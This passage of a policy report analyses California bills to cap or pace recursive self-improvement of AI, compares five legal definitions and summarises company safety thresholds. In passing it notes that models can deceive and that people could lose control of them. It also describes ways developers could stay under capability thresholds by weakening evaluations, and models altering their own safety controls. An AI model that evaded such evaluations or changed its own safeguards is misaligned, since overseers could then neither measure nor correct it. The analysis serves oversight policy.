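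Within hours, several rivals backed Amodei's general call to slow down. In the two-part newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis, now the former chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. The four men's support for a slowdown does not commit them to the law that Amodei outlined on November 30.

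That outline, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls an early one, has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
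- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the kind of access employees have.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- An agency would set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability above which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Senator Becker's bill also includes a waiting period, but the two plans differ on compute. In September, Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. Parekh reports that he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Under a compute-share cap, a company with excellent safeguards gets the same allowance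 as one with none. Thresholds avoid this, but they work only if evaluators can measure both a model's abilities and the quality of its safeguards.

Amodei's plan is stricter than Becker's in one respect. Becker's cap would let a company that stayed below it train a model of any ability, but the agency in Amodei's plan could stop that training run even without an immediate emergency.

### Why Amodei opposes a general pause

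Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits in areas such as medicine, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

These are objections to stopping all AI development, but State Senator McNerney's moratorium would stop only self-improvement. Companies could still sell their existing models and build better ones through human research, so the public would lose fewer of the benefits than under a full ban. The worry about authoritarian states still applies, because a foreign laboratory could keep automating its research while Californian companies could not.

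Amodei thinks that slowing down to gain an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those dangers directly. But at 75 days per model, the middle of his range, the waits would add up to a year only after five generations, or more if companies did useful work on the next model while they waited.

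Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter, at 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more model generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

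Competition explains much of the difference. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called that "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If only one company waited 75 days each generation, it could be five months behind after two generations. This is a good reason to bind all the leading American companies at once, but a California law that reached all of them would do that too.

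### How well the argument for pacing holds up

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, examined the employees' argument as three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response.

The institute finds support for the first claim, though with a lot of uncertainty. In one safety research project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. It is less clear whether models can choose which experiments are worth running, or how much automation speeds up AI progress overall. Anthropic's benchmarks showed ability growing faster after its Mythos models, but benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In November the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models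 were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which makes an acceleration more plausible, at least at Anthropic.

The claims about danger and pacing rest more on reasoning than on measurement. The institute worries that models could gain abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons before anyone has built defences. It also worries that people could lose control of models, or that a company could gain great power by keeping for itself models far better than any the public can use. It considers these risks plausible if research speeds up a lot, but cannot say how likely they are.

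They nevertheless want the government to prepare now. If it waits for a crisis, they argue, frightened politicians may choose something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. They favour measures that would cost little or still be useful if the danger turns out to be small. These include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. None of the institute's 23 recommendations is addressed to a state government.

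The institute proposes a conditional slowdown. Experts would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research or to products that spread existing AI more widely. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

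California's reserve power would fit this approach fairly well, since the state would act only once research created a material risk of catastrophe. A cap that applied from the first day would not, because it would limit research before anyone had shown that a threshold had been crossed. But Becker's cap would push compute toward uses the institute favors, since a company at its limit could use any additional chips to serve customers or make models safer.

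### The White House's voluntary alternative

President Trump has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for his administration's preferred term for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* identifies the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards also include protections against unintended system access and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

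*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Newsom has made the same complaint, accusing Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", as Newsroom America reported. Press accounts of the Accord mention no limit on self-improvement. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as described even if its models do nearly all the research on their successors.

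The Accord has an advantage in timing because the companies can start carrying it out immediately, while an ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would not take effect until 2028. The White House is also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine.

### What the companies have said about California's proposals

Amodei has come closest to a response. On December 7, the day the senators announced their bills, he wrote on X that Anthropic would support or try to amend state and federal bills depending on how well they matched his five principles. He did not mention the senators' bills or the November report. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation of the whole post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

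If Anthropic follows those principles, it should welcome Becker's waiting period and independent evaluators but ask him to replace the compute-share cap with capability thresholds. It might also object to the discretion Becker would give Cal OES. In the post, Amodei argues that agencies with unlimited power to block models often become lenient because nobody makes them justify their decisions, and that agencies that must justify them in court are stricter. He offers this as an observation, without evidence, and admits that it can look like self-interest. A formal process would let companies contest a limit, but it would also make it harder for a future governor to loosen one quietly.

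OpenAI, Google, Meta and the White House had apparently not commented publicly on California's report or bills by December 8. The bills were then a day old, but the report had been out for almost three weeks. OpenAI had set out its general position on November 30, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

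The companies' positions could affect whether a bill passes. Amodei says he concluded in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic, then much smaller, gave the bill cautious support, but Newsom vetoed it. Amodei also says much of the lobbying over SB 1047 happened in private, so a company that has said nothing in public may still be working for or against Becker's bill.

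### Whether a state law would get in the way

Suppose that Congress passes a pacing law and leaves California's rules in force. The table shows how four pairs of hypothetical rules would combine.

| Federal rule | California rule | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Wait 90 days |
| 90-day wait | 60-day wait | Wait 90 days |
| Self-improvement capped at 20% of compute | Capped at 10%, with another definition of self-improvement | Keep two sets of accounts and obey both limits |
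| 75-day wait that allows safety research | 75-day wait that forbids all internal use | Do without the new model for safety research |

A company can satisfy two waiting periods of different lengths by observing the longer one. Complying with two compute caps would be a nuisance, but possible. California would obstruct the federal plan if it prohibited something the plan relies on. Anthropic's 14-day wait lets staff use the new model for safety and security work, but under the broader description of Becker's bill, the state could keep them from using it at all. An exemption for safety work would solve this.

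China is a harder problem because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, by Amodei's estimate, and repeated waits could use up that lead. A federal waiting period would carry the same risk, but the federal government could also tighten chip export controls to protect the lead, or offer to slow American research if China did the same. China would have less reason to give anything in return if California had already slowed that research. Cal OES could relax its limits to help the negotiators, but only if the statute let it consider foreign policy.

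State laws have already served as models for federal proposals, which is the strongest reply to the charge of obstruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan by a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, to copy California's SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law. The plan would then bar states from making their own rules. A state law can thus give companies a reason to want a national law, but the companies may ask Congress to block stricter state limits in exchange.

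Anthropic's position on that exchange has changed. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that federal law override state law only on the safety functions the federal law covered. Under that approach, a federal waiting period could have displaced California's. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which would let California require a longer wait. He also admits that the leaked federal text his staff drafted went too far in overriding state law. He had not read it himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

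SB 53 is an imperfect precedent for a cap because it mostly requires companies to disclose information, which burdens them far less than slowing their research would. A federal law may not come soon, either. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation in the Senate, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. California could prepare for either outcome by passing limits that expire once an equally strict federal rule takes effect.

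## The case against capping self-improvement at all

The critics disagree about what is wrong with a cap. Some doubt that AI can improve itself in the way the warnings describe, so they think a law would regulate something imaginary. Others expect self-improvement to work and want the results soon. These views conflict, since China, for example, cannot use self-improvement to overtake the United States if self-improvement doesn't work.

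The best-known critics were responding to Dario Amodei's call for national pacing, or to the idea of self-improvement in general, rather than to California's proposal. Most of them wrote before the November report came out. Their arguments bear on a state cap, but the critics might not all oppose one.

### Whether self-improvement is clear enough to regulate

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" means in "self-improvement". Suppose one model writes practice problems for a new model, another grades the answers, and engineers decide which problems to keep. The new model may be better than the old ones, but it is hard to say that any of them improved itself. Salvaggio thinks the answer depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system and how the system determines that one attempt is better than another. He quotes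 a technical paper's remark that every improvement loop relies on the assumption that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, but there is no answer key for choosing a research question. Salvaggio argues that many copies of one model will converge on the same ideas without varied input, much as a microphone howls when it picks up its own loudspeaker.

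He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but did very badly at the rest. They did not take feedback, and they kept pursuing approaches that were obviously failing.

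This is good evidence that those agents could not run a research project alone. It is weaker evidence about later models, an objection Salvaggio expects. It also doesn't measure how much the same agents could help a scientist who picks the question and tells them when to start again, which is closer to how AI companies work now. To rule out every possible cap, a critic would have to show that AI adds little to research even with people in charge, because research could advance faster than safety checks even if AI never runs the whole process itself.

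Salvaggio's question is a stronger objection to the governor's definition of RSI, because it is unclear which contributions would count as "human input". But a legislature could avoid the word "self" and restrict particular acts. To enforce Senator Becker's waiting period, the state would need to know whether a company had used a new model to train another, which it could determine without deciding whether anything had improved itself. If Salvaggio is right that the loop is unlikely, a narrow cap would also do little harm. His critique is a better argument against a broad cap, which would restrict useful work to prevent an unlikely explosion.

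### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Salvaggio also considers who benefits from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted it in 1965, and Salvaggio calls it one of the promises of the AI boom. His essay appeared the week Anthropic planned to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had also commissioned METR's November estimate of its research speed, and it redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying the evidence might help competitors.

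*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's federal plan "regulatory capture". Sacks was objecting to the plan's cost, although the term usually means that an industry controls its own regulator. He described the plan's requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for instance, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

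This objection applies poorly to Becker's bill, which would cover only the five laboratories moving fastest. It applies better to the baseline standards that the November report recommends for all AI developers. Exempting small models carries its own risk, since safety advocates have long warned that people can download some of them and remove most of their safeguards through customisation. But a laboratory is unlikely to rely on a small custom model to design its next frontier system, so the exemption matters less for a cap on self-improvement than for other safety rules.

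Some writers suspect a financial motive behind calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei asked for one while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend their investors' money. A slowdown that bound everyone would let each company spend less on new models without falling behind.

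The danger could be real even if both suspicions are correct. They would rule out a cap only if all the evidence of danger came from people who profit from the warnings, and some of it does not. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, counted the hacking actions itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, which is unlikely to raise either company's share price.

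Distrust of the companies does not always lead to opposition to regulation, either. Karpf thinks the current race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither was discussing California, but both object mainly to who writes the rules. A public agency that set limits using independently verified figures would partly address that objection.

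Sacks would prefer no approval system. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," referring to fears about AI (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks the laboratories should slow down on their own and that product liability, under which makers pay for harm their products cause, should discipline the industry. Light regulation is popular with AI founders and investors. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes enthusiasm for the White House's approach at San Francisco's Tech Week in October.

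One clear advantage of liability over a cap is that no official has to guess the right percentage. But courts award damages after the harm, and a model that a company uses only to build its successor has no customers who could sue over a faulty product. Outsiders can still be hurt, as Hugging Face was in the episode at issue in Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawsuits might be enough if serious failures always started small and in plain view, giving companies time to learn from them, but not if the first serious failure could be a permanent loss of control.

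### Whether a cap would hand the lead to China

Some developers accept that AI could build better AI and are trying to make it happen. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers were already trying to close the gap in June, when Anthropic said that its Mythos model was getting closer to self-improvement.

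People who welcome recursive self-improvement argue that if each model builds a better one, slowing the first step postpones all the later models, along with whatever they would have contributed to medicine or energy. Supporters of a cap can accept this and still think the delay is worthwhile for safety. The two sides then disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much a delay would reduce the chance of one.

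Competition with China makes delay more harmful. Amodei's midpoint estimate of the American lead is nine months, or about 274 days. If a waiting period delayed each generation of models by 75 days, the lead would disappear during the fourth generation. If companies did enough work during the wait to reduce the delay to 15 days, the lead would last for 18 generations. Both calculations assume Chinese companies keep up their present pace, but they might slow down too if they depend partly on copying American advances.

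It is less clear what losing the lead would mean. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities the lead is in, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors. Opponents of a cap need to answer that last question, because their argument works best if self-improving AI is both powerful enough to decide the contest and obedient enough to serve whichever country builds it first.

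China's position is changing. On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Trump met Xi Jinping three days later and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But jacquesthibs notes that the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, that some may read it as only the journal's view, and that the Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail. None of this would justify a plan that depended on China's restraint.

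Better drafting cannot fully remove the objection about Chinese competition, which applies to any cap that slows American research appreciably while Chinese research continues. The objection does not apply to a cap so loose that no company reaches it, and it is weak against a law that only gives the state the power to impose a cap later. The state could also write a cap that lapses if a foreign developer comes close to overtaking American companies, but those companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

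### Whether a cap would slow safety research and science

AI companies use the same models to build new models, to look for faults in existing ones and to do other research. On November 30, for example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A law that kept Anthropic's staff from using those models would have delayed this warning. It would also have delayed Anthropic's discovery of the attack, but somebody less willing to publish might have found it in the meantime.

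How much research a law would hold back depends on the kind of limit, as the table shows.

| Limit | Safety and security research | Other science |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute for self-improvement | Continues, unless the work also counts as self-improvement | Can use the freed compute, but better models arrive later |
| Wait before a new model may help to train another | Can use the new model at once | Can use the new model at once, but its successor arrives later |
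| Wait before any internal use of a new model | Has to use older models | Has to use older models |
| Minimum share of compute for reducing risks | Gains compute | May lose compute |

The third limit would do the most harm to safety research. Anthropic's models greatly outperformed two human researchers on one safety project, so losing access to a better model for two or three months could matter. The San Francisco Focal lists such a delay among the powers in Becker's bill, but it also lists the minimum share of compute for reducing risks, shown in the last row. If a company used 30,000 of its million daily chip-hours to reduce risks, a 10% minimum would raise that to 100,000. More compute would not fully replace a better model, especially for studying that model's own faults, so exempting safety work from the delay would protect it better.

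An exemption for safety research is hard to write because some of that research also helps make models more capable. A tool that reveals why a model gives wrong answers can help a safety team find deception and help engineers train a stronger model. This objection would defeat every cap only if nobody could ever tell the two kinds of work apart. Many cases seem easier to classify, such as testing whether a finished model will help with a cyberattack.

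### Whether a cap would protect the leaders and hide the research

A percentage cap could make it harder for smaller companies to catch up. For example, a leader with a million chip-hours a day might use 20% of them, or 200,000, for self-improvement. A challenger with 250,000 chip-hours that concentrates on research might devote 60%, or 150,000. A 20% cap would not affect the leader, but it would limit the challenger to 50,000, reducing it from three-quarters of the leader's amount to one-quarter.

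Becker's bill would have this effect only among the five laboratories it covers, according to Focal News. The effect is a fault of percentage caps, not of all limits. Setting the same maximum number of chip-hours for every company would favour the challenger, and a waiting period would treat the two companies alike.

Concealment is a harder problem. In May, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, a figure Salvaggio cites. If a law counted that work towards a limit, Anthropic would have a reason to stop publishing such figures. Companies could also describe research as work for customers, or move it out of California. Even companies that obeyed a compute cap could try to get more research out of each chip-hour. If engineers halved the compute an agent needed for an experiment, 200,000 chip-hours would be enough for twice as many experiments,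 and the state could not later take away their knowledge of how to do it.

This argument defeats every cap only if regulators would know less with a cap than without one. That is possible if the state relies on voluntary disclosure, but Becker's bill would require monthly, independently verified reports. The San Francisco Focal adds that the process for triggering the limits could include working with companies on alternatives to intervention. This would give companies a reason to be open with the state. It could also let five of the most powerful AI companies negotiate their own limits, which is much closer to the usual meaning of regulatory capture than the costs Sacks complained about.

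## How a law could define recursive self-improvement

Any cap, waiting period or ban must define the work it restricts. The governor's office, the senators and the AI companies use similar words for quite different things, and the people who first wrote about self-improving machines were not writing legal definitions.

### Where the term comes from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement. In a 2008 essay with that title, he described an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking,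 so that each improvement helps it find the next.

Either description would help a court little. Good's description applies only once a machine outperforms everyone at everything, which is too late for a cap to be useful. Yudkowsky's describes a program that edits itself, but today's developers use an old model to help train a new one, without changing the old one.

The word "recursive" adds another difficulty, because it describes what happens over several rounds. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip, can process its own code and run faster afterwards, but doing so again brings no further gain. A regulator who saw only the first round of improvement in an AI system could not tell whether later rounds would also stall.

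*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, shows how hard it is to legislate in Good's terms. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people's mental abilities in many kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower standard than Good's, and a lawyer could argue that existing models already meet it.

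A law on self-improvement needs a narrower test. This section compares five, each illustrated with a sample sentence written for this report, not taken from an actual bill.

### A model that designs its successor without human input

> *Illustration:* "Recursive self-improvement" means the design of a frontier model by another AI model without human input.

This is close to the governor's definition. It covers only complete automation, so a single human approval is enough to escape it.

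Suppose a team of agents spends three months choosing the data, network design and training method for a new model. A manager reads a two-page summary and approves the plan in ten minutes. That ten-minute review counts as human input, so the project falls outside the rule, even if the manager would have approved any plan.

Requiring more approvals helps only if reviewers have time to think about each decision. If the agents make 1,200 design decisions a week, one reviewer working 40 hours has two minutes for each.

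The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a British bill with more careful wording, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It covers AI research by systems that act with "material autonomy". A system does so if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage", so a single approval at the end would not be enough.

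The draft also has a rule that disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it applies only to the section on dangerous skills such as hacking. A manager might therefore keep an automated research project legal by approving every stage without reading the plans. A California bill could prevent this by applying both rules to research. Regulators would then have to judge whether approvals were genuine, perhaps by checking how often reviewers reject proposals and whether they can explain the ones they accept.

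### A list of activities

A law could say, for example, that a developer engages in recursive self-improvement if it uses an AI model to choose or run experiments, create or grade training data, or write software for training a frontier model.

With a list, a company can see what the law restricts without deciding what "self" or "improvement" means, and an inspector knows what to look for. The drawback is breadth, since this sentence covers almost every engineer at an AI company who uses a model to write code.

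ControlAI's list is broader still, ranging from forming hypotheses and designing reward systems to manufacturing specialised chips, although the requirement of material autonomy narrows it. The boundary matters in that draft because a person who intentionally pursued automated AI research could go to prison for life.

A list can also omit important activities. The sample sentence, for instance, does not mention a model that decides which research teams get more chips, though that could affect progress more than much of the coding. A company could also rearrange its work to avoid the listed activities. If the law restricted models that grade training data, engineers could have a model write a grading program once, then grade the data with that program, which is ordinary software. ControlAI deals with this by making its list a set of examples, so a court could add similar activities. That makes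 evasion harder but leaves honest companies less sure of what they may do.

### The share of research that AI does

A law could say, for example, that a developer engages in recursive self-improvement if AI models perform more than half of the research and engineering work on its next frontier model.

A share test would detect a gradual handover of work from people to models, whichever tasks moved first. It differs from Senator Becker's compute-share cap, which counts chip-hours rather than work done.

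AI's measured share of the work depends heavily on the unit used. In a project with 100 tasks, models might do 90 that would each take a person two hours, while people do the other ten, which take 40 hours each. AI then does 90% of the work measured by number of tasks, but only 31% (180 of 580 hours) measured by the time the tasks would take people.

Neither figure shows who directs the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) distinguishes software engineering from "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. One company could hand nearly all of its engineering to models while people kept control of the direction. Another could have models choose the direction while a large staff carried out their plans. A share test would probably catch the first company and miss the second, although the second has given up more control.

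A developer near the limit could comply by giving people more minor tasks and counting the hours. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in Congress uses a measure that is harder to inflate this way. It would let federal evaluators ask developers for estimates of the work that AI completes "without human review" and the methods behind them, according to Rep. George Whitesides's office. The bill would use the figures only for monitoring. If a cap depended on them, companies would have a reason to add superficial reviews.

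### What a model can do

> *Illustration:* A frontier model is subject to this section if it can complete at least half of a set of AI research projects that would each take a skilled person two months.

A capability threshold lets a regulator act before a company has used a model for research, because evaluators can test the model as soon as its training ends. The sample sentence adapts a proposal in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique of the company's policy. It would stop development when an independent body judged that a model's "time horizon" had passed two months. A model with a two-month time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months.

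Time horizons are mostly measured on software tasks with clear goals, so a high score does not prove that a model can choose good research questions. A test of one model may also understate what several weaker models could do together. Unless the law also named the activities it restricted, it would cover any model that passed the threshold regardless of how it was used, even if the company sold it only to accountants.

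A developer could stay below the threshold by testing the model with poor tools or too little computing time, or by dividing the necessary skills between two models. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this in its rules on dangerous skills, which treat test thresholds as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. A company therefore could not rely on a low score if experts had good reason to doubt it.

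### How fast progress is going

For example, a law could state that recursive self-improvement is taking place if AI assistance has at least doubled a developer's rate of progress for three months in a row.

Of the five tests, this is the closest to what supporters of a cap fear, which is that development will move faster than safety checks. It covers any method of self-improvement, including future ones. But someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI assistance, and the company could credit its gains to extra chips or better staff. It could also leave its strongest unreleased model out of the measurements.

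IFP points out that full automation of AI research might only keep progress on its current trend, for instance if useful training data runs short. People could then lose track of how their models are built without triggering a rule based on the pace of progress.

The test can also only detect fast progress after it has happened. At double speed, a company would make six months' worth of progress during the three months that the sample sentence requires.

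### The thresholds that AI companies already use

The leading companies' voluntary safety policies include thresholds for AI research. Most of these thresholds measure either a model's ability or the pace of progress.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. The latest version is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026.

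The two readings can be far apart. Suppose progress rises with the square roots of research labour and compute. Doubling researchers' productivity would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would take a fourfold gain in productivity. A legislature that borrowed the phrase "doubling AI progress" without saying what has to double would invite the same dispute in court.

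Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which a model can reach either by working as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

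The critique that proposed the two-month limit finds three faults in the Critical level. Its test of speed applies too late, after about three years' worth of progress. OpenAI certifies the result itself, and self-improvement was the only category in its GPT-5.5 safety report without external evaluators. The framework does not define "generational improvement" or "several months".

The three-year figure depends on that last gap. At five times the old speed, seven months would bring 35 months' worth of progress, but three months would bring only 15. The superhuman-scientist test could also apply earlier. Even so, a company that can decide what "several months" means can postpone its deadline, so a statute would need to give a number.

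The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses two thresholds. One applies when use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other applies when a model could fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google for a similar cost.

It is unclear whether any company has reached its own threshold for self-improvement. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That would put Anthropic close to the doubling in its threshold, if the doubling refers to capabilities. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, which is separate from its level for self-improvement.

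That announcement is still useful to anyone drafting a law because it shows a company acting on uncertainty. An inconclusive test would favour the developer if a statute applied only once the state had proved that a model crossed a threshold. A statute that applied whenever evaluators could not rule this out would require the developer to produce better evidence or accept the limit.

### Four cases under the five definitions

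The differences are easier to see in four cases. In the first, engineers use a coding assistant and approve each of its changes. In the second, a model writes or grades training data for another model. In the third, a team of agents runs experiments, with one person signing off. In the fourth, an AI system speeds up the chip code a company uses in training.

Three of the definitions depend on facts about the whole company or the model, so the table needs some assumptions. Suppose that AI does 40% of the research work in the first case, 20% in the second, 80% in the third and 2% in the fourth. Suppose also that only the agents in the third case can do two-month research projects, and that only they double the company's pace.

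| Case | No human input | List of activities | More than half the work | Capability threshold | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant, with engineers approving changes | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Model that writes or grades training data | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Agents running experiments under one sign-off | Outside | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered after three months |
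| AI that speeds up chip code for training | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Most supporters of a cap would want to restrict the team of agents, but the definition closest to the governor's doesn't cover it. The list does, but it also covers three uses of AI that many engineers would consider routine. The share test and the capability threshold seem to separate the cases well, though this depends on the assumed numbers. If the coding assistant did 60% of the work instead of 40%, the share test would cover it too, even if engineers approved every change.

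The chip code shows why feedback alone is a poor test. A better model can write faster code, which helps to train a still better model, but if the new code made a 60-day training run 1% shorter, it would save only about 14 hours. Training data is a harder case because the gain could be small or very large, and nobody can read millions of examples. A law that required human approval would have to specify whether approving the instructions for making the data is enough.

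Combining the tests works better than choosing one, and IFP's conditional slowdown does so by attaching thresholds to particular kinds of research.

For example, a law could bar the developer of a frontier model that passes the capability test from letting it choose or run experiments for a successor unless a person with the time, information and authority to reject them has approved each material stage.

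On the same assumptions, this rule would restrict only the team of agents. The company could keep using the agents if it hired enough qualified reviewers, and the work would slow to a speed that people could follow. The rule would fail if the capability test were easy to cheat, and it would not help if a model below the threshold were dangerous. It also regulates conduct, so a compute-share cap based on it would still need a way to count chip-hours.

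### The definitions in the bills

Press accounts describe the definitions in the California bills without quoting them, and small differences in wording would matter. Focal News says Becker's bill targets AI systems that "build more capable successors". A bill with only that wording could cover a team of agents with a human manager, because the phrase does not require people to be absent. A day later, The San Francisco Focal used the narrower phrase "without human intervention" for both senators' bills.

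The second article also lists limits on automated AI research separately from limits on frontier research in general, so Becker may rely on more than one definition. Separate definitions would be sensible if the bill keeps these limits apart, because a company whose work fell outside a narrow definition of RSI could still face limits on automated research.

Senator McNerney's moratorium may instead be too broad. KTVU reports that it would apply to "self-improving artificial intelligence", without the word "recursive". Read literally, that could include a customer service program that adjusts its answers after each complaint but never designs another model. The San Francisco Focal refers to the development of RSI "technology", which might cover research tools as well as finished systems.

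Representative Khanna's rule against models that change their own safety controls is fairly clear, since an investigator could compare the settings before and after. His ban on models that "recursively self-improve", in Stan's account, has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's description. A company could argue that its model has never improved itself and has only helped train a separate one.

The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act describe AI systems that autonomously research and develop "subsequent AI models", so despite the Act's title, it would not matter whether the old model had changed. McNerney and Khanna could use the same phrase, but they would need to say how much human direction the work can involve and still count as autonomous.

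## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The case for a cap assumes that AI is speeding up AI research, and a law based on the pace of progress would need someone to measure the speed-up. The best evidence from autumn 2026 differs between two companies. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its code.

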